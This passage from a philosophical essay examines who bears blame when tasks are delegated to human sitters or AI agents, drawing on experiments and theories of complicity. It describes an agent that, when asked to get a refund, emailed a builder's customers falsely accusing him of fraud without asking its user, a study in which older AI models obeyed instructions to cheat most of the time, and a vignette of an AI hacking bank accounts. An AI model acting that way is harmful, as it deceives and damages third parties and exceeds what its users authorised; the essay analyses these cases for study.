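The differences between these approaches show up in four versions of the house-sitter case. In each, the neighbour's workshop burns down.

In the bonfire case, the owner asks the sitter to burn a heap of cuttings beside the fence in a dry August, and sparks reach the workshop. In the porch light case, the owner asks the sitter to leave a light on overnight, and a hidden fault in the wiring starts a fire. In the shed case, the owner forbids fires but knows that the sitter burned down a shed at the last house, and the sitter lights a barbecue anyway. In the fireworks case, the owner also forbids fires, and the sitter, who has excellent references, surprises everyone by letting off fireworks.

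The table gives the likely conclusions. "Purpose" stands for Bazargan-Forward's theory and "authority" for Garcia-Godinez's. The last column covers the case where the owner employs the sitter.

| | Purpose | Authority | Negligence | Employer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bonfire** (within the mandate, foreseeable) | The owner had no wrongful purpose, but did help to cause the fire by asking for it. | The owner pays, and both may deserve blame. | The owner was careless to ask for it. | The owner pays if the sitter was careless. |
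| **Porch light** (within the mandate, unforeseeable) | The owner had no wrongful purpose. | The owner pays but has an excuse against blame. | Nobody was careless. | The owner pays nothing, because the sitter did nothing wrong. |
| **Shed** (outside the mandate, foreseeable) | The sitter was not carrying out the owner's request. | The sitter pays, and the owner may also be liable. | The owner was careless to leave this sitter in charge. | It depends on whether the barbecue counts as part of the job. |
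| **Fireworks** (outside the mandate, unforeseeable) | The sitter was not carrying out the owner's request. | The sitter pays. | Only the sitter was careless. | The owner probably pays nothing, because fireworks are no part of the job. |

Bazargan-Forward's theory gives no special reason to blame the owner in any of the four cases, because the owner never wanted anything bad. If the owner had hated the workshop and asked for the bonfire in the hope that it would spread, the owner would be accountable for the fire's malicious purpose, even if the sitter knew nothing about it. But people who trust a house-sitter seldom have such hopes, so the theory is less relevant to trust than to cases like hiring a thug.

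In the original barbecue case, the sitter was allowed to use the garden and was cooking supper, not doing anything on the owner's behalf. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes permission to do something from the power to act for another person, and the owner had given only permission. The remaining question is whether the owner was negligent, which depends on what the owner knew, or should have known, about this sitter. An owner with good references and no warning signs would not be at fault.

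This suggests that step 3 is too broad. It holds people responsible for whatever the party they empower foreseeably does. Anyone who lends a car can foresee that the borrower might have an accident, so step 3 would make every lender partly to blame for ordinary accidents. Under the negligence rules, liability depends on whether the lender created an *unreasonable* risk, given what the lender knew about the borrower. Step 3 is plausible for delegates if it is restricted in the same way.

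### The responsibility gap

A human delegate who exceeds their authority can deserve blame and owe compensation. An AI agent can do neither if, as Porter and colleagues assume, it cannot be responsible for anything. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) calls this the majority view among philosophers. If the agent in the builder's case exceeded its mandate, Garcia-Godinez's rule would require the agent to pay, although it has no money.

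Philosophers have worried since the early 2000s that such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame. Their argument is that people deserve blame only for what they could control and reasonably foresee. The user wanted a refund and did not know about the emails, and the company's engineers had never heard of the builder. The agent chose its own method but cannot be responsible for it. The argument concludes that nobody deserves blame for the false accusation.

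The philosopher Maximilian Kiener cites a real case in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Her mother stepped in before she could get hurt. Kiener points out that people may know that such products will sometimes make bad suggestions, but not when or why, or how to guard against them.

Responsibility doesn't require that much foresight, however. The owner who requests a bonfire in a dry August isn't excused by not knowing which spark will reach the workshop. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls failure a normal part of AI agents. An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can misread the user, lose track of the context or misuse a tool. If such failures are normal, both users and companies can foresee that some will happen.

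The user and the company controlled some of what led to the emails, even if they did not control the emails themselves. The user chose to connect the whole email account, and the company could have made the agent ask before accusing anyone of fraud. When people make such choices carelessly, there is no gap in responsibility, because they deserve blame for the carelessness.

But knowing that agents sometimes fail may not be enough to make a particular user careless. The snow machine dealer also knew something worrying about the buyer, but the court wanted something more specific. The case against a user whose agent had written to strangers the week before would be much stronger than the case against one who had only read that agents make mistakes.

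Sometimes an agent will still do harm even though everyone took reasonable care. As in the porch light case, nobody deserves blame, but the neighbour has lost a workshop. The law can decide who should pay without finding anyone to blame. Kiener adds that somebody may still be answerable, meaning obliged to explain to those affected what happened and perhaps to apologise.

### Who might fill the gap

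People can sometimes take on responsibility they would not otherwise have. A user might promise in advance to answer for everything an agent sends from their account, much as a guarantor promises to cover a tenant's rent. Such a promise could settle who has to explain, apologise and pay, and Kiener thinks societies should settle such questions before harm occurs. But the promise can't make the user blameworthy, just as a guarantor isn't to blame when the tenant misses the rent. It also relies on volunteers, and careless users may be the least likely to volunteer.

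Another reply is that owners are morally entangled with what their agents do, whether or not they volunteer. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. Most people would find it disturbing if the driver felt no worse about it than a bystander. Similarly, a user whose agent has slandered a builder can't treat it as bad news about a stranger, because the message came from the user's account and served the user's interests. The user therefore has a reason to respond even if they aren't at fault. But the company is entangled too, so this doesn't show that the user should pay instead of the company.

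Custers and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility among those who make, deploy and use a technology. None of them has full control or a complete overview, but many have some influence. People later in the chain may notice a problem they cannot fix, and they then have a duty to report it. The law could presume that everyone involved is liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care, and could make each liable for only part of the harm.

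This would help the builder, who could not otherwise find out whether the accusation came from the model, the user's instructions or a badly designed permission screen. It would also discourage companies from simply blaming the user. Custers and colleagues list this as one way liability can fail, because the law may hold liable whoever was nearest to the machine. They acknowledge that their proposal could discourage innovation, would not close every gap, and would leave courts to work out the details.

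*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* places more of the responsibility on those who receive and use a service. Its author, Mark Burgess, starts from the idea that whoever comes last in the chain has the last chance to refuse. The software that runs an agent need not follow what its language model recommends, and nobody has to use the agent. Users also accept terms and conditions that pass much of the risk to them.

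This is partly true, but someone who is able to refuse may not know enough to refuse wisely. Taken literally, the principle would also make the builder's customers responsible for believing the emails, since the customers were further downstream than the user. The builder also had not agreed to whatever terms the user accepted.

Burgess acknowledges that an agent's decision may not be traceable to any particular human. He imagines people treating agents as artefacts at first, then like children, and eventually as responsible individuals. A European Parliament committee once suggested giving AI and robots legal personhood, but Custers and colleagues report that the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda. Even as a legal person, an agent could not compensate the builder unless somebody gave it money or insurance.

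Buddeberg thinks that requiring a person to approve each action works only if that person can understand what the system proposes, knows the relevant moral and legal considerations, and has enough time to weigh them. These conditions are hard to meet for a medical diagnosis that nobody can explain, but easier for an email, because a user can see that a message calls somebody a fraud without knowing how a language model works. However, the user can approve the email only if the agent stops to ask, and Data & Society argues that users can't oversee agents unless the companies that build them design ways to do it.

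### Delegator, dog owner or buyer of a faulty product

Like a delegator, the user in the builder's case set a goal and left the agent to find the means. The agent also wrote in the user's name, which may be why the customers believed it. But it is unclear whether software can accept a role or make a promise, so Bazargan-Forward's and Garcia-Godinez's accounts may not apply.

On Blomberg's version, someone who phones a sleeping friend to keep them from missing a train gives the buzzing of the friend's phone a purpose, though the phone has promised nothing. A user who tells an agent to make the builder's life miserable could similarly give its emails a malicious purpose. The actual user wanted only a refund, so the purpose was legitimate, but the agent chose the wrong means.

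The user of an agent may be more like a dog owner. Dogs act unpredictably and cannot pay for what they break, and their owners can decide how much freedom to give them. The law can therefore make the owner pay regardless of fault. An email permission is a little like a leash, and a user who has seen the agent write to strangers is like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone.

The comparison between users and dog owners has limits, because owners don't ask their dogs to negotiate with builders, and normally only the owner decides how a dog behaves from day to day. Since the company can still change the agent, the user is more like someone who hires a guard dog from a trainer who continues to retrain it. If the dog bites someone, the trainer should not escape liability just because someone else was holding the lead.

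If a faulty toaster starts a fire, the buyer usually deserves no blame and the manufacturer has to pay. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), some legal scholars treat AI as a product in this way. American law recognises faults in design, manufacture and warnings, and anyone the product harms can make a claim. Buddeberg notes that the European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive with AI in mind. An agent that emails strangers without asking might well have a design fault or inadequate warnings.

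Product liability may still leave the builder without compensation. It mainly covers injuries and property damage, but the builder has lost contracts and reputation. It can also be hard to show that the product was faulty. Custers and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands itself to avoid hitting a passenger plane and damages something on the ground. The drone has still done what it was supposed to do. The company might similarly argue that its agent was supposed to pursue debts persistently, and that the user asked it to.

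The word "user" covers people with very different amounts of control, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Custers and colleagues describe the aircraft industry as one where manufacturers build planes, airlines deploy them, and users book tickets or send freight. With a weapon, the users are the commanders who choose when to deploy it. Passengers don't usually share responsibility for a crash, but commanders clearly can share responsibility for an attack. Someone who asks an AI agent a question is more like a passenger, but someone who gives it a payment card and a dispute to settle is somewhat closer to a commander.

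The right comparison therefore depends on the details. If the user had set the agent to ask before sending anything, and a software fault had bypassed that setting, the user would resemble the buyer of the toaster. If the user had instead told the agent to do whatever it took to get the money back, the user would look much more like a careless delegator.

In the original case, the user was perhaps somewhat careless to give the agent broad access and no limits, but did so for an innocent purpose and had no specific warning. The company was better placed to prevent the harm, since it knew far more about how its agents fail and could have required confirmation for all users. If the law followed the rule for dog owners, the user might still owe the builder money, but the company should contribute, probably more than the user.

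## How people assign blame when a task is handed over

When people blame someone for a delegate's conduct, most do so without consulting a legal or philosophical rule. Economists and psychologists have studied these judgements by letting people delegate things such as an unfair decision or a chance to cheat, then recording what they do and whom others blame.

### Letting someone else be unfair

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, explain that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

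Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to know whom the recipients would blame. In the main version of their experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four, and each group divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, called the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 for each of the two recipients. The dictator could also hand the decision to the second player, who gained as much as the dictator from the unfair split. One of the recipients could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

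A dictator who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points in punishment on average. If the dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the dictator lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected delegation to reduce their punishment, as 17 per cent delegated when recipients couldn't punish anyone and 56 per cent when they could. These percentages come from only about 35 dictators in each version, but in a further version with ten rounds, the punishments followed the same pattern and delegation became more common over time.

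Bartling and Fischbacher also propose calculating each player's share of responsibility from how much their choices raised the probability of the unfair result. In the main version, the unfair split had a 39 per cent chance before anyone made a choice. Second players chose it 40 per cent of the time, so delegating raised the chance by about one percentage point, and the second player's unfair choice then raised it to 100 per cent. The dictator's share is therefore (0.40 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 2 per cent.

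This measure explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of the players' intentions and 21 per cent for one based on the result alone. But dictators who delegated bore about a quarter of the points that the two players lost, far more than 2 per cent. Recipients may have blamed them for not choosing the fair split themselves. Step 3 has some support as a description of ordinary judgement, since people assign part of the blame to someone who hands over power that another person misuses.

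People blame the person who delegated much less if the misuse doesn't happen. When the second player chose the fair split, the dictator who had delegated lost only 0.24 points, despite taking the same risk with the recipients' money.

In another version, dictators could delegate to a die with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, they lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as after delegating to a person. An AI agent chooses what to do, as the second player does, but has nothing to lose, like the die. If people have to punish someone, they may therefore punish the user of an agent more than someone who delegates to a person.

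Blame can shift even when an intermediary has no real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which one player could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing to share with a recipient. An observer could punish only the player who took the money, but punished taking it from the intermediary less than keeping it from the recipient directly.

Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that when there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. They attribute this to the spokesperson's style of delivery.

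### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The first experiment had 597 participants in four groups, each of which reported the rolls in a different way.

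| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves. | about 95% |
| They gave the machine a rule for each of the six possible rolls. | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine. | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people often avoid profitable lies because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. Someone who writes a rule telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and think of the setting as a request for good results. The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues mention that American regulators took action against an AI writing tool that turned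 users' vague guidance into reviews with specific false claims.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Honesty also fell when participants had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The methods also differed in more than vagueness, since the dial had seven settings while participants who trained the machine chose from only three sets of examples. But the main findings were the same when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest participants.

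In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did with every method, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when they could use examples or the dial. The honesty rates of those who delegated were almost the same as in the first experiment. People seem to have taken advantage of vague methods without being more eager to delegate because of them.

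Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment, participants reported income subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans 85.0 per cent, a small difference. How people gave instructions mattered more than whether they gave them to a human or a machine.

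Human delegates followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more if they complied. The AI models followed about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die experiment. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may refuse more or less often. The most effective safeguard was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions. A human delegate's discretion to refuse protects third parties from the delegator as well as from the delegate's own mistakes.

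### Blaming the user, the AI and the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five experiments on how people judge harm done through AI. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a user had talked to it. On separate scales from 0 to 100, they rated how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. One experiment, with about 160 people, compared three versions of the story.

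| What happened | Brown's blame | AI's blame | Brown as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank. | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| Brown told the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decided to hack the bank. | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| Brown mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decided to raise money and to hack the bank. | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

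Participants blamed Brown much less when the AI chose the means, but their ratings hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. This is surprising, because in that version Brown had asked for nothing. Some participants may have been reluctant to give a very low blame rating to anyone the story mentioned.

The drop from 87 to 50 might reflect Brown's intentions as well as the vagueness of the request, since the version with the explicit order calls Brown malicious. Carro and Lagnado did not test a version in which Brown asks for quick money while hoping that the AI will steal it. Other people can rarely tell such a person from an innocent one, so someone who wants to profit from wrongdoing has a reason to give vague instructions, like the participants who turned the dial towards profit.

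Another experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI asked Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in the same role, whether giving the instructions or carrying them out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI as less free to refuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly argues that people see the AI on a work team as constrained by its role, so they place more of the responsibility on the human when it is unclear who is responsible.

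Evidence from other settings is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

People blamed Brown less when the story included the AI's developer, even though Brown behaved more carelessly in that version. Brown asked for quick money and then went grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised, and the developer had not tested the system's security properly. Brown's blame rating fell from 50 to 36, and Brown's rating for causing the losses fell from 51 to 38. The developer's blame rating was 82, and the AI's ratings did not change significantly. When Brown had explicitly ordered the hacking, adding a developer did not significantly change Brown's blame.

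This could mean that people blame a user less once they know that a company was also at fault. But Brown's blame fell even further, to 28, in an experiment that involved no developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants could give everyone a high rating, so the scales didn't force them to lower Brown's. They may have blamed Brown less simply because they had more candidates to consider, and this could also explain part of the developer's effect.

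The user in the builder's case resembles the Brown who asked for quick money, because each had an innocent goal and an agent that chose the wrong means. If participants judged the user similarly, they would put much of the blame on the software. But many philosophers think software cannot deserve blame, and if they are right, this judgement doesn't help the builder find anyone to pay.

AI that only gives advice seems to relieve people of slightly less responsibility than a human adviser does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice, on a scale where higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. The average was 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI. Participants punished those who followed the advice about equally in both cases.

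### Whether users feel responsible

Other people's blame might matter less if users held themselves responsible. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) distinguish an immediate feeling of having done something from a later judgement that one caused it. They measure the feeling by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, because people tend to experience the two as closer together than they really are when the action is voluntary and causes the effect.

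In the first of two experiments, participants pressed a key, and a computer responded by speaking a command that led to a further outcome. The second used a game to make the outcomes more meaningful. Participants felt agency over the computer's first response but had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome. But they judged that they had caused the final outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. In an earlier experiment with pairs of people, leaders also felt no agency over the final outcome, so the missing feeling may have more to do with delegation than with computers.

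Restricting people's choices can also make them feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Some could choose from six actions each time, while a support system limited others to one. If the drone crashed, participants with only one action felt less responsible, which seems partly reasonable because they had less control. But they didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than the other participants did.

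Trust may make people less watchful even when they accept responsibility. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to pay enough attention to take back control if something went wrong. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when using such a vehicle, but their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over.

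People who only take advice from AI may still regard the decision as theirs. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, one participant who had seen an AI's reasoning said they felt that "the authorship was mine". Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions after delegating, but found no clear pattern. The evidence suggests that people often don't feel responsible immediately, but may still accept responsibility when they think about what they asked for. It does not show that AI generally makes users feel innocent.

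### Delegation as cover, and how to write the rules

Experiments like these show whom people blame, which can differ from who deserves it. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, Brown's blame fell by more than 20 points, although Brown had made the same request and the bank had lost the same money. If the ratings reflected only what Brown deserved, the description should have made no difference. Similarly, recipients tend to be lenient toward a dictator who hands an unfair decision to someone who stands to gain from it, but this doesn't show that the dictator deserves leniency.

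The experiments are better evidence about why people delegate. The threat of punishment more than tripled the proportion of dictators who delegated, which suggests that some people delegate to avoid blame. Köbis and colleagues also found that participants who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. But most participants in their later experiments, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. People who delegate to save time or get better work may have no interest in avoiding blame.

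A rule based only on a user's explicit instructions would reward people for being vague, since "get my money back, whatever it takes" mentions no wrongdoing. The negligence test avoids this because it depends on what the user had reason to expect, for instance from the agent's past behaviour.

Product design can also make it harder for people to avoid blame by giving vague instructions. Köbis and colleagues recommend always letting people choose not to delegate, and avoiding interfaces that make it easy for them to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. Didion and colleagues want systems to make users reflect on their responsibility. An agent working on the builder's dispute could ask whether it may contact anyone besides the builder. A user who said yes would find it harder to deny responsibility for the emails. If the user said no and the agent obeyed, it wouldn't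 send them.

Rules also have to allow for how juries and judges think. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If ordinary people blame a user less when they hear about more components, a user's lawyer has a reason to talk separately about the language model, the tool and the careless developer, while the developer's lawyer has a reason to dwell on the user's instructions. Courts could reduce the effect of such descriptions by asking what each person or company could have done to prevent the harm.

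## What makes a supporter share in another's wrong

The rules for delegates do not cover the chatbot subscriber, so the case against the subscriber has to rest on complicity. The same goes for people who praise or vote for a party that uses its power for its own purposes.

A person can be complicit only if someone else does wrong, and a strike that kills civilians may be a tragic accident. So suppose the officers knew the building was full of families and had almost nothing to gain by hitting it, and the company kept supplying its models after similar earlier strikes. Then both the army's attack and the company's decision to keep helping were wrong. The subscriber pays only the company, so they could share in the attack only by sharing in the company's help to the army.

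### Taking part

In February 1945, hundreds of Allied bombers set fire to Dresden, killing about 25,000 people by historians' current estimates. Some 8,000 crew members flew in the raids, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, none of them would be responsible for the firestorm.

In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something people do together, is enough to make a person accountable for what the group does. Under his "complicity principle", participants are accountable for the resulting harm however little difference each of them made. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the crews that bombed Germany owe regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for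 peace with Germany, unlike someone who spent the war at home in Iowa. There would be something wrong with a crewman who didn't care what had happened because his own plane made no difference.

This seems right about Dresden, but the principle may hold too many people accountable. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Holly Lawford-Smith imagines that Manu overhears his workmates saying they want to play rugby in the park. Some people are setting up a picnic in the way, so to help the game along, Manu shouts at them, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Kutz writes that when people's participatory intentions overlap, what each does for the group expresses the will of the others too. The workmates would then be accountable for what Manu did, although they knew nothing about it. Lawford-Smith considers revising the principle so that Manu shares in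 what the group does but the group does not share in what he does.

With or without the repair, the subscriber is not complicit under the theory, because someone who pays for help with letters does not intend to do their part in arming anybody. The theory does cover an investor who buys shares to help the company win more army contracts, and an engineer who adapts the model to find targets. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, wants to extend Kutz's principle to people who take part knowingly, even if they don't intend to further what the group does. The extended principle would cover an engineer who dislikes the project and does the work anyway, but it wouldn't obviously cover the subscriber, who knows about the army contract but may not be taking part in it.

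Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think Kutz confuses contributing to a project with participating in it here. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project from outside, but doesn't join the troop or act with it, and so doesn't participate. If contributing from outside can make someone complicit, the subscriber may be complicit after all.

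### Making a contribution

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that a person can be complicit in a wrong only by causally contributing to it. The principal commits the wrong, and an accomplice contributes to it through what the principal does. For example, someone who pays a hitman causes a death and has to answer for hiring him, but the hitman commits the killing and has to answer for it.

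An accomplice's contribution doesn't have to be necessary. Someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the tools help him break into a house, even if he could have managed without them. Likewise, someone who eggs on a kidnapper is complicit if the kidnapper takes encouragement from it, even if he would have gone ahead anyway. If the kidnapper takes no notice, egging him on may still be wrong, but on Gardner's view it isn't complicity.

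Gardner also discusses the arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Even if that's true, the dealer is responsible for his own sales in a way that he isn't responsible for his competitors'. He can use his competitors' sales to justify his own only if he sold the weapons to prevent those sales, and he sold them for the money. An AI company might similarly say that a less careful rival would have taken the army contract. On Gardner's view, this helps the company only if keeping the rival out was one of its reasons for signing.

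The distinction between principals and accomplices doesn't mean that accomplices deserve less blame. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg's reply to views of this kind, compares a killing in which Stringer shoots the victim himself with one in which he brings about the death through Omar, who acts freely. Blomberg thinks this difference does not by itself reduce Stringer's blame, and that Omar presumably deserves full blame as well. Two people can therefore each be fully to blame for the same killing. But Stringer intends the death in both versions, so we can infer little from the example about customers, who usually don't intend any such harm.

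A causal theory can also explain Dresden, if it counts contributions that might have mattered. When four marksmen in a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment, none makes a difference, since the other three bullets would have killed him anyway. But each would have made a difference if the other guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin call such an act "potentially essential" and judge it by what people could have expected beforehand. They say the same of each bomber crew, and add that the crews' actions together *were* the firebombing. On this second description, the crews are joint principals rather than accomplices.

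### A case to answer

According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, the book starts from a question put to Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières. After a health talk in a poor country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

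Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity, with three conditions:

- the person contributes to the wrong, neither by accident nor against their will;
- they know that they are contributing, or ought to know;
- they know that what they are contributing to is wrong, or ought to know.

A supporter can share in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. A supporter who meets the conditions has "a case to answer", and may have a very good answer. In the Rwandan refugee camps after the genocide of 1994, the forces that had carried out the killing hid among civilians and used them as a shield. Aid organisations brought food and medical care, knowing that the militias would divert some of it. The United Nations refugee agency even let militia leaders draw up the lists of people entitled to food. Lepora and Goodin consider the aid organisations complicit in the abuse of the refugees,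 but they think medical help was right at the height of the cholera epidemic.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of blame in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*. Complicity always counts against a person to some extent, which philosophers call *pro tanto* blame. Whether the person deserves blame overall depends on everything else, including how they respond once they know what they are part of.

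Step 3 sets a similarly low threshold, since it also covers anyone who knowingly helps a party without sharing its purpose. The step is plausible, even for a subscriber who has read about the army contract, if "shares responsibility" means that such a person has a case to answer. But if it means that the person deserves blame overall, the step is false, because every nurse in the camps would then deserve blame.

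### A subscriber, a promoter and an engineer

Beyond the threshold, Lepora and Goodin grade complicity by how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for the contribution, how large the contribution is, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends on acting voluntarily and on the two kinds of knowledge in the threshold. If any of these is missing, the contributor bears no blame.

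The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how guilty the person who commits it is. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim, the principal, has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress. Sam chose freely, so he can deserve more blame than Jim even though he is only a contributor.

Another summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function as a sum:

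blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Four people connected with the AI company show how this works. The first is the subscriber, and the second is another subscriber who pays the same fee but hopes the army will keep hitting civilians. The third is a promoter whom the company pays to praise the chatbot. The fourth is an engineer who adapts the model to choose targets, without much enthusiasm. All four know about the army contract and the earlier strikes. The numbers are invented, and every factor runs from 0 to 1. The badness of the strike is 0.9 for all four. The last column repeats the calculation with badness, contribution and shared purpose on scales from 0 to 100.

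| | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame (scales to 1) | Blame (scales to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.007 | 72 |
| Hostile subscriber | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.647 | 136 |
| Paid promoter | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 368 |
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 4,059 |

For the engineer, the first result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.495. The ordinary subscriber comes last on both scales, which seems right. But the hostile subscriber comes first on one scale and third on the other, although nothing about these people has changed. The sum adds a product of three factors to a product of two, so how much shared purpose counts depends on the scale. The sum also counts sharing the purpose of a massacre as no worse than sharing the purpose of a petty theft, unless the score for sharing a purpose somehow includes how bad the purpose is.

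The formula is therefore better as a list of questions than as a calculation. The review mentioned above describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but likely to help people think through their own situation. The contribution score alone combines six questions, including how near the act is to the wrong, whether the person can undo it, and whether they helped to make the plan. The engineer scores high on most of these, because the army needs the adapted model and uses it to pick the building. Having no say in the plan would not clear the engineer. Lepora and Goodin think that even a scientist who does a technical job on a nuclear bomb purely for pay and to someone else's specification is complicit.

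People who work for an organisation may also be more deeply involved in its wrongdoing than the size of their contribution suggests. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues that a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the institution they work for. Stanbury and colleagues give the more everyday example of a doctor at a fertility clinic that pushes expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The doctor had no part in the marketing, but the clinic can't sell most of the treatments without doctors to provide them. A colleague who neither provides the treatments nor objects to them is in a different position, which Stanbury and colleagues call acquiescence.

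An engineer who works only on the letter-writing features and keeps quiet about the army may look like that colleague. But the comparison is a little generous to the engineer, because improving those features can also improve the model that the army uses.

### Whether buying is taking part

Lawford-Smith asks the same kind of question about people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. She reports that garment workers in Bangladesh have worked 14 to 18 hours a day for wages well below what a family needs, and that hundreds have died in unsafe buildings. Most shoppers have some idea of these conditions.

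Companies only make what people will buy, and Lawford-Smith accepts that consumers taken together are a cause of the injustice. But a group can't be responsible for what it does if it has no control over it, and consumers have no way of deciding anything together. If one of them said "we should stop exploiting the poor", another could fairly ask who "we" are. The question of responsibility therefore has to be about individual shoppers.

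An individual shopper isn't a joint author of a company's wrong either, because joint authorship requires something like a shared plan, and companies do not plan their production with each person who buys a T-shirt. The exception is a firm with a few powerful customers, such as a maker of haute couture. AI companies have customers of both kinds. A ministry that spends a fortune on a company's models and negotiates what they may do helps make the company's decisions, unlike a subscriber who pays a standard fee on standard terms.

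Lawford-Smith then considers whether shoppers condone the injustice, or connive in it by deliberately overlooking it. Some probably do, but others choose a shirt because the shop is near their work, money is short, or they put their moral effort into something else. Neither the company nor other shoppers can see these reasons, so they can't infer from a purchase that the buyer forgives how the company made the shirt.

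Her firmest conclusion is that regular shoppers can expect to contribute to particular injustices at least some of the time, because their purchases sometimes lead shops to order more. This conclusion depends on how likely one purchase is to change anything, a question that arises for every small contribution. Responsibility also requires knowledge, and companies work hard to hide how they produce things. Most shoppers probably feel uneasy or indifferent rather than approving, which lessens their blame but doesn't remove it.

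She therefore concludes that buying is not *participation* in Kutz's sense, since hardly anyone buys a shirt in order to take part in exploiting someone. It can still be complicity if contributing is enough. That doesn't mean everyone has to boycott the goods, since avoiding complicity altogether may be impossible or too much to ask of buyers when supply chains are obscure and the alternatives are no better.

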